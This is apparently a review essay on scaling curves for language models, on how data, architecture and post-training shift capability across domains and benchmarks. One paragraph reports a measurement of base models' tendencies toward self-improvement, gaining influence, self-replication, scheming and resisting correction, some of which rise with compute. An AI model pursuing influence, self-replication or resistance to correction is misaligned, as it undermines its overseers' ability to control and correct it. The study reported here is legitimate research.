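With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percent on US English, depending on the training corpus. Singaporean English kept pace with US English, while Sri Lankan English lost 0.5 to 0.9 percent and Nigerian English lost 0.3 to 0.8 percent. In models trained on the Common Pile, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at 1e20 FLOPs Nigerian English was about 5 percent behind US English and Singaporean English was about 2 percent behind.

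These speeds correlate closely with how many English speakers in each country were online when linguists collected the texts, at 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties on all three corpora. The starting levels showed no clear relation to that number. Ten countries are a small sample, and internet users are only a proxy for the amount of training text, but the correlation is good evidence that data can determine the slope of a curve when the difficulty of the material barely differs.

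The researchers also varied model size and training tokens separately. Increasing model size changed the relative standing of the varieties in much the same way as increasing compute. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens improved its performance on all the varieties but didn't change the gaps between them. A larger model may have room for rarer patterns that a small one can't retain, however much text it is trained on.

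A third experiment used statements about risky behaviour by AI systems, which Anthropic had generated with a language model. Held and colleagues measured the probability that base models gave to the answers matching the behaviour. This probability rose with compute for statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. For statements about scheming and resisting correction, it stayed flat or fell, by as much as 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Where it rose, it rose faster for models trained on the two web corpora than for those trained on the Common Pile. These results measure tendencies in continuing text rather than abilities, but they show that the direction of a curve can differ between groups of questions for the same models.

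### Knowledge needs parameters and code needs text

The same compute can be split differently between parameters and training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens uses 6e20 FLOPs, as does a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. A compute-only curve puts both at the same point. If one domain benefits more from parameters and another from text, the two models will rank differently in each.

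In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOPs. At each budget, they found which model size had the lowest loss on the correct answers to factual questions and which size was best for code. They compared both with the best size for general text, taken from Meta's work on Llama 3.

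Larger models trained on less text did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code. The researchers saw this pattern on half of their 19 datasets and then confirmed it on the other half.

Their training mixture was about 58 percent documents rich in facts and 20 percent code, so the difference could have come from the mixture. To check, they trained new sets of models at 6e18 FLOPs, varying the share of code from 11 percent to more than 80 percent and the share of factual documents from 22 to 85 percent. Adding code lowered the loss on code more than moving up to the next compute budget did. It also made the best model size for code larger. At this budget, changing the mixture could change the best model size for a skill by almost 50 percent.

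Even with equal shares of the training data, factual questions still needed more parameters than code. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress. A model can reuse the rules of a programming language, but it can't work out one country's capital from another's. The gap in parameters at equal shares is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the domains themselves differ.

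The study has two weaknesses. It varied the mixture only at the smallest budget, and equal shares of documents don't give a model equal practice. If 40 percent of the text is code, a model sees the same constructions millions of times, while the same share of factual documents may mention a particular fact only once or twice. The need for parameters could come from that rarity. But having many rarely repeated facts is arguably what makes knowledge a different kind of domain.

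The direction of the result agrees with the framework from Cai and colleagues and disagrees with Sloth, although the skills are only roughly comparable. The effect is also much smaller. Roberts and colleagues found that the choice of validation set changed the best model size by a little over 30 percent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 percent at the three largest. In the two observational studies, the best sizes for different skills were about a hundred times apart, a gap that now looks like a product of their data.

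This matters when a baseline combines older and newer models. The largest GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, and Llama 2 7B on nearly 300. If the pattern holds that far from the best balance, the shift towards more text per parameter helped code more than knowledge at the same compute, even where developers didn't change the share of code in the training data.

### How much the data explains

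In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) addressed the question using 92 existing base models from 2019 to 2024, recording details of each one's architecture and training text. Many developers don't publish their data mixtures, so the researchers estimated these by having the models generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and using a classifier to sort the texts into web text, code, books and other categories. Where they could check the estimates against published mixtures, the estimated and actual shares of web text had a correlation of 0.92.

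They then trained two predictors based on decision trees for each benchmark. One used only a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and the other could also use details of its architecture and data. The table shows the average error, in points, on models left out of the fit. The first column shows the error from predicting the median score for every model.

| Test | Median score | Size and tokens | All features |
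|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Exam questions (MMLU, five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Adding the other features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3 percent on one mathematics test and 28 percent on LAMBADA. Most of the features that mattered described the data or were tied to size, while other architectural choices had small effects.

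The middle column is more relevant to a compute-only baseline. Model size and training tokens alone remove about two thirds of the error on HellaSwag and MMLU, but less than a third on HumanEval. A single curve through many model families therefore fits scores on everyday scenes and exam questions fairly well, but fits programming scores badly. Even the full predictor misses HumanEval scores by about 7 points on average, so its description of the training data probably omits much of what matters for code.

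Models pretrained on more than 20 to 25 percent code tended to score higher on HumanEval and lower on language tests. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues checked this by training 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. About 8 percent code was best for language alone, and 15 to 25 percent was a reasonable compromise between language and code.

The fitted models also show signs of training on the test task. Phi and SmolLM, whose developers used synthetic data, produced more question words when generating freely, and models that produced more of these words tended to score higher on ARC Challenge and Winogrande. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues stress that associations among existing models don't establish causes, since developers who change their data usually change other things too.

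In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of the training recipe from that of the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public corpus and a public training recipe, which includes the architecture and training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered. They trained models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new corpora, using up to 1e19 FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

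At 1e19 FLOPs, the newer data had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer model design had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. On a compute-only curve, better data lowered the threshold by about 1.1 powers of ten and better design lowered it by about 0.6.

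Part of the 12-fold gain may come from choosing data that suits the benchmarks. Patel and Han mention that builders of newer corpora use classifiers trained to pick out text that improves a model's measured performance. If that performance is measured on benchmarks like those in the final comparison, the filtering mildly prepares the model for the test. An average of ten benchmarks also can't show whether the newer data helped every domain equally.

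Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. They argue that poor text harms a large model less than a small one because the large model has more capacity to spare, and that strict filtering leaves so little text that developers of large models would have to repeat it many times. They also think compute efficiency understates the value of model design, whose main contribution was to make very large training runs possible.

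### A common order of skills

Although data strongly shapes the curves, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that models trained on different corpora learn things in mostly the same order. They followed ten models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia projects, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to the first trillion tokens of training. About every 20 billion tokens, they tested the models on 91 small tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capital letters.

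For each model, the researchers noted when it first passed 80 percent accuracy on each task, and ranked the tasks by that time. Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came first, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder and combined tasks. Within a single run, compute rises in proportion to tokens, so ranking the tasks by the compute needed to reach 80 percent gives the same order.

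The most informative pair is Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from LLM360. Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet the orders in which they learn skills correlate at 0.87. This correlation would be hard to explain if the training mixture alone determined which skills come first.

Model size seems to affect agreement more than model family does. OLMo 2 1B agrees better with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which was trained on an older and quite different corpus, than with the larger OLMo 2 13B (0.72). This fits Held and colleagues' finding that relative performance shifts with model size. Some of the agreement between small models may be artificial, though, because the researchers ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last place, and small models probably fail many of the same tasks.

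The result also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu, Sun and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They point out that a weak model can reach most of its best score early without being able to do the task. If its best score is 10 percent, it reaches 80 percent of that at only 8 percent accuracy. This is a reasonable defence of the fixed threshold, but it means the study only supports a common order in which tasks become feasible and doesn't establish a common shape for the whole curve.

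The order in which tasks emerge follows partly from how they are built. A model that can't form "running" can't put it in capitals, whatever text it was trained on. But the combined task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it depends on in only 54 of 76 comparisons, so the dependence is looser than this example suggests. The evidence is strongest for steps of complexity within simple language tasks. It is much weaker on whether programming is harder than history, since each of those domains contains easy and hard tasks.

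Liu, Sun and colleagues extracted a vector for each task from a model's activations while it solved examples correctly. They used these vectors and the learning curves of the other tasks to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. Tasks that a model handles in similar ways tend to improve together, so this similarity could be used to group tasks instead of a benchmark's subject labels.

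### How regular the curves are

All of these comparisons assume that scores or losses follow a curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether performance on 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested in 2024 followed a simple function of pretraining loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, results fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

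Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion about training data. When they measured loss on C4, a set of filtered web pages, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

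The last comparison covers ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Performance on Commonsense QA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in one study but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss.

Held and colleagues blame most of this irregularity on how researchers ask and score the questions. They tested three formats on MMLU:

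| Format | Variation explained by scale | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed, score the letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| Options not listed, score the answer text | 68% | 57.7% |
| Options listed, score letter and text together | 61% | 81.3% |

The third format is nearly as accurate as lettered multiple choice and recovers most of the second format's regularity. Held and colleagues also found reasonably regular loss curves on nine other benchmarks, using an existing set of models trained with up to 1e21 FLOPs.

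The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues describe what happens under common practice and say that better measurement may overcome the difficulties. Held and colleagues chose their format because it gave smooth curves. That is sensible for forecasting, but it means the smoothness they report is partly a result of that choice.

Held and colleagues forecast accuracy in two stages. They use compute to predict the loss on a task's answers, then use an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. The second stage also fitted models from other developers, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI's "model ladders" of 2024, sets of small models trained at increasing scales, support a similar two-stage forecast.

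This success doesn't help separate a domain from its data. As with the principal capabilities of Ruan and colleagues, targeted data only moves a model along the second curve. The data affects only the first stage, where loss depends on compute, and that stage must be refitted for every corpus.

In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models on one corpus, SlimPajama. Some were ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right. Most were diffusion models, which fill in masked words and can do so in other orders. The researchers averaged the scores of ten model designs on eleven benchmarks at each of five compute budgets, from 6e18 to 1e20 FLOPs. These averages provide a simple screening of how many benchmarks are usable at small scale.

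Wang and colleagues kept the eight benchmarks on which scores rose clearly with compute and dropped three others. Accuracy on WinoGrande stayed at chance, reaching 50.8 percent at the largest compute budget, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Scores on BoolQ fell as compute increased. Scores on COPA, a test of cause and effect, rose, but it has only 100 questions and a standard error of 4.8 points, so it would have contributed about two thirds of the noise in a nine-benchmark average.

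WinoGrande scores were flat at 1e20 FLOPs because its threshold lies above the compute range that Wang and colleagues used, so the flat result doesn't make it a bad test. Across the 92 larger and more varied models of Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, accounting for model size and training tokens reduced the error in predicting WinoGrande scores by about two thirds, as much as on MMLU.

Their results also give a rough check on whether a slope stays the same when the corpus changes. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics, the ordinary models rose from 61.1 percent at the smallest budget to 67.7 percent at the largest. After correction for guessing, the slope is about 0.5 per tenfold increase in compute, the same as for GPT-3 in 2020. The extrapolated threshold is roughly 1.3e21 FLOPs, about a third of GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was helped by solved examples in its prompts. This is a noisy estimate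 from a single benchmark, but it is consistent with better training recipes lowering the threshold while the slope depends on the test. For the varieties of English, however, the rate of improvement varied with the amount of data.

### When loss stands in for ability

Pretraining loss seems to predict capability more reliably than compute does, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under this condition, a given loss corresponds to a given level of capability across changes in scale, architecture, training settings and tokenization.

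Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied pretraining when new text runs short. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on parts of the Dolma 3 corpus, and extended the training by either repeating the text or adding paraphrases of it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, plotted against validation loss, followed a single curve for both methods and all model sizes. Models this small can hardly score on tests such as GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, but the same was true of their loss on the answers.

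Some of the paraphrases were written as questions or FAQ pages, which resembles training on the test task, but they gave no visible advantage beyond the lower loss. An average over several tests could still hide a gain on one of them. All the text also came from one corpus, so the result doesn't show that models trained on different data have equal ability at equal loss. The reversals that Lourie and colleagues found suggest that they don't.

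The diffusion models show that architecture can also break the relation between loss and accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy broadly follows loss across their designs, and the two measures do rank the designs similarly, but the standard diffusion model was more accurate than its loss would suggest. Trained with 1e20 FLOPs, it had the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 8e18 FLOPs, about 13 times less compute. Ordinary models trained with close to 8e18 FLOPs averaged about 37 percent on the eight benchmarks, while the diffusion model averaged 40.9 percent. An ordinary model needs nearly 4e19 FLOPs to reach that score, so the diffusion model needed about 13 times as much compute as an ordinary model to reach the same loss, but less than 3 times as much to reach the same accuracy.

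The difference also varies by task. On LAMBADA, the diffusion model scored 29.6 percent, while ordinary models with similar loss scored 17 to 19 percent and an ordinary model trained with the same compute scored 30.8 percent. On HellaSwag, the diffusion model scored 33.4 percent and the ordinary model with the same compute scored 40.1 percent. Both models learned from the same corpus, so changing the architecture alone altered which test looked harder.

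## 2023 to mid-2026: Measuring what post-training adds to a base model

Controlled training runs can show how much a curve owes to its corpus. To use a curve as a baseline, researchers also need a unit other than points for how far a finished model lies above it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as that unit. They applied it to techniques that improve a model after pretraining, including prompting methods and access to tools as well as further training. The calculation has four steps:

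1. Train a model with compute C, dividing it between parameters and tokens as efficiently as possible, and measure the model's score p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an equally well-balanced model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

If scores follow the logistic curve, the result equals M = 10^(δ/b).

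Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results rather than their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the largest GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times. The table gives four of the estimates, with the compute used for the extra training as a share of the original training compute.

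| Enhancement | Gain where it helped most | Gain elsewhere | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | over 7 on other questions | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | over 67 on mathematics | about 5 on science and engineering | 10% |
| The same text, plus a majority vote over many answers | over 2,000 on mathematics | over 6 on science and engineering | 10% |
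| Learning from human feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions | none on many language tests | 0.3% |

The gains differ far more between domains than one would expect from the resources used. One set of scientific text improved results as much as using about 5 times the compute in science and engineering, and at least 67 times the compute in mathematics.

The lower bounds may be too high. Toolformer started from GPT-J, whose training text differed from OpenAI's, so the factor of 20 includes any advantage GPT-J already had on these tests. GPT-3 also had too little training text for its size. A better-proportioned model could have matched it with less compute, and step 3 requires the compute of that better model. The true gain could therefore be below 20. Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate and more on the overall pattern. They also measured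 each gain at only one scale, although some techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, help large models more than small ones.

### The gain from reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. About a year later, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the gain from this training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It fitted an S-curve of scores against pretraining compute to OpenAI's GPT series, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA science questions. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave ratios between 1 and 100, with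 a central estimate of 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest thinking budget was 4 times as large on a mock version of AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students, as on GPQA Diamond. In domains with too little data to fit a curve, the researchers could only compare scores. Reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about a tenth of Epoch AI's benchmarks, and barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photo was taken. The researchers think reasoning training helps most where a computer can check answers and where laboratories have worked hardest. They found exceptions, including a test of open-ended creative answers on which reasoning models beat GPT-4.5.

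A compute-equivalent gain also depends on how steeply scores rise with compute in each domain. According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, accuracy across many developers' models rises by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 points on the hardest MATH problems for each tenfold increase in compute. At these rates, a 20-point improvement equals the gain from about 46 times as much compute in science but about 15 times as much in mathematics. A larger compute-equivalent gain may therefore reflect a domain where scores rise slowly with compute, rather than a larger effect of post-training.

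If OpenAI's later models also had better designs and data, the curve for the GPT series overstates the effect of compute by including the effect of those improvements. This makes the curve too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too small.

Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, and without it the model showed about half the total gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a logarithmic scale. If the total is tenfold, training and extended thinking each contribute a factor of about 3. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison also assumes that the newer model is the older one plus reasoning training, which outsiders can't confirm.

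### How far fine-tuning moves a threshold

A single compute-equivalent gain doesn't show how the effect grows with the amount of training. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured this by fine-tuning intermediate checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on different amounts of task data. They plotted accuracy against pretraining loss L and fitted

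accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Accuracy stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises linearly with slope A. E, where the rise begins, comes earlier than the threshold of a compute-only curve, which is defined by the halfway point.

On MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models began to succeed. The shift was the same for all three model sizes at equal loss, and more data made it larger. For D examples, the researchers describe the shift as

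E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then estimated where emergence would occur without fine-tuning by setting D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose, for example, that models start to succeed at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers E by 0.1, so models with ten examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning should start to succeed at a loss of 1.9.

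Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, using only models that still scored at chance before fine-tuning. Their best estimates of E were within 0.1 of the true values. In some cases, they could predict emergence in models trained with up to 4 times the compute of any they had used.

This answers part of the earlier dispute about whether small models can be used to predict a jump. It could also help with a baseline by estimating a threshold that no model without task training has reached. But the estimate still includes the effect of any practice on the task that the model got from its pretraining text. The method also needs fine-tuning data very similar to the test questions. MMLU has no training set, so the researchers fine-tuned on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions.

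### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, without training it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier model also without reasoning training, and with the reasoning model o3-mini. The table shows scores in percent, and its last two columns give the difference from GPT-4o in log-odds, after correcting the GPQA scores for guessing.

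| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 minus GPT-4o | o3-mini minus GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 | +1.0 | −1.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 | +1.7 | +4.2 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
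| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 | +0.5 | −0.9 |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test. Its clearest advantage over both GPT-4o and o1 was in factual recall. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that it answered questions about people with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent for GPT-4o and 55 percent for o1. In mathematics, o3-mini improved on GPT-4o by far more than GPT-4.5 did, and in science o3-mini led GPT-4.5 by a smaller margin.

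The change in compute from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is the same in every row. If only compute had changed, the log-odds differences would be proportional to the slopes of the domains' scaling curves. On that assumption, mathematics responds to scale at least as strongly as factual recall does, and fixing software bugs responds much less. The AIME figure is uncertain because the test has only a few problems.

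GPT-4.5 was not a base model. OpenAI post-trained it with example answers, human feedback and new techniques that used data from smaller models, and some of its improvement in mathematics may have come from that data. OpenAI did not give the model's training compute in its announcement or system card, so the scores alone aren't enough to place it on a curve that shows the effect of compute alone.

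o3-mini also differs from GPT-4o in more than reasoning training. Its poor factual recall probably comes from its small size, since o1, which also had reasoning training, answered 47 percent of the SimpleQA questions, more than GPT-4o. This fits Roberts and colleagues' finding that models need parameters to store facts. Scale helps more on one of the two programming tests and reasoning training helps more on the other, so it is risky to treat programming as one domain.

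These contrasts don't show up in an overall score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and o3-mini scores 141, with overlapping margins of error.

### Drawing out abilities or creating them

A model can score above its baseline because post-training taught it something new or made it use an ability it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

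In a hypothetical test of two problems, a base model solves one with probability 0.3 per try and the other with probability 0.01. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Training raises the average success rate on a single try from 15.5 to 45 percent, but lowers the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 tries from 96 to 50 percent.

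Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on six mathematics benchmarks. The post-trained models led on the first try, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. With 128 tries on Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points. In one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images, but the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

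With enough tries, a base model might reach right answers by luck. The researchers therefore read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. Memorisation by Qwen2.5 could also explain the results, but hardly any of the problems it had memorised came from Minerva Math, where the base model also came out ahead.

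Post-training can add ability through distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of tries. In contrast, the reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues examined mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce.

Studies that trained models for longer found that reinforcement learning added more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that sustained training modestly improved reasoning, though learning the answer format had a much larger effect. Its results also partly support Yue and colleagues. The researchers tested 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them when given 64 tries at each. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic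 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum.

*Select and Improve* (2026), an experiment with artificial arithmetic problems, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It fine-tuned models on worked solutions that reasoned forward, backward or in a mixture of both ways, then applied reinforcement learning. Models that knew one strategy learned to extend it from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, but their overall accuracy stalled at about 50 or 60 percent. Models that knew both learned which strategy suited each type of problem. Reinforcement learning thus improved how models chose and executed strategies,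 while the strategies themselves came from fine-tuning. If the same holds for language models generally, whether an ability counts as new depends on which training stage researchers take as the starting point.

### How little training is enough

Another way to tell elicitation from teaching is to limit how much a model can learn. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the improvement available from fine-tuning. At two bytes per parameter, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which is too little to store a skill such as arithmetic, so the skill must already have been in the model.

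*Bits That Count* estimates how much generalisable information a model gains in training. When training elicits an existing ability, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of the model's best performance, while teaching a new ability takes more information. Researchers could apply such a measure to several domains and compare how much of the gain in each came from abilities the base model already had.

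*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. Pretraining compute therefore affects both the baseline and how much a fixed amount of post-training can add to it.

Hassid and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that post-training can also give a model new abilities. Besides the mathematics models described earlier, they trained models on about 2.6 million programming questions with answers, using roughly 100 billion tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model that started from random weights, and so had no earlier abilities to draw out, scored 51.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The same fine-tuning raised a pretrained Qwen2.5 model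 from less than 9 percent to 60.3 percent.

By the 6ND formula, its entire training took about 8.4e21 FLOPs, less than GPT-J's. But its training solutions came from much stronger models, whose compute this figure leaves out. With just 10 billion tokens of pretraining on general text, most of the models closed between 25 and 84 percent of the gap to the fully pretrained models.

Models that Hassid and colleagues trained only on mathematics did poorly at programming, and models trained only on programming did poorly at mathematics. This included the fully pretrained models. Pretraining improved performance in the domain a model was then trained on, but it did not help that training transfer to the other domain. They used supervised examples and no reinforcement learning, and they chose domains that need little knowledge of the world. Commercial developers also usually train on many domains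 at once, which may transfer better.

### Did progress speed up only where developers trained?

If reasoning training mainly helps in the domains that developers target, reasoning models should have changed the pace of progress more in some domains than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for this using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a separate index of mathematics benchmarks, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes with 50 percent reliability.

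The researchers fitted eight types of curve to each measure's early data and checked how well they predicted the next six months. For the first three measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that leading reasoning models improved by 14 ECI points a year and leading models without reasoning training by 6.

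WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Since WeirdML is also a programming test whose results a computer can check, ease of checking can't explain the difference by itself. The difference fits the idea that gains depend on what models were trained to do. But only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, so a change in pace could have gone undetected.

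The three accelerating measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, so they can't show whether progress in writing or medical advice sped up too. At about the same time, developers also used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out more reasoning, and evaluators and users gave them more computing power to do so.

### Scores that depend on computing power at test time

Inference compute is the computing power a finished model spends on answering, and using more of it can raise a score without further training. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models at the UK AI Security Institute, allowing far more inference compute than evaluators usually do. The models could submit answers repeatedly. The researchers counted a success if any submission was right, and used the best score where answers could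 earn partial credit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
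| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software engineering gained little partly because its usual limit was already high and the researchers less than doubled it. HealthBench is a better example of a weak response, since raising the limit 625-fold made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

The rules for submitting answers also mattered. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so comparing models at a small budget can understate recent progress. If a reasoning model gets a large budget and the base model answers only once, the comparison will attribute some of the gain from extra inference compute to training.

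In Davidson and colleagues' estimates for mathematics, taking a majority vote over at least 64 answers raised the lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain from 67 to 2,000, with no further training. A fairer baseline would give base models about as many tokens as post-trained models use, for example by sampling several answers and choosing the most common one. The conditions still wouldn't be equal, because base models rarely make good use of a single very long attempt.

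### What a gain above the baseline contains

Hassid and colleagues' scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model allow a rough breakdown of a gain. They scored the base model under both strict and lenient rules for answer format. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, and its competition column averages four sets of problems from recent contests.

| Model and scoring | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
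|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, strict format | 4.2 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Base model, lenient format | 61.8 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| Base model, lenient format, any of 5 tries | 84.2 | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuned base model, one try | 93.6 | 47.9 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining, one try | 79.5 | 27.1 | 44.4 |

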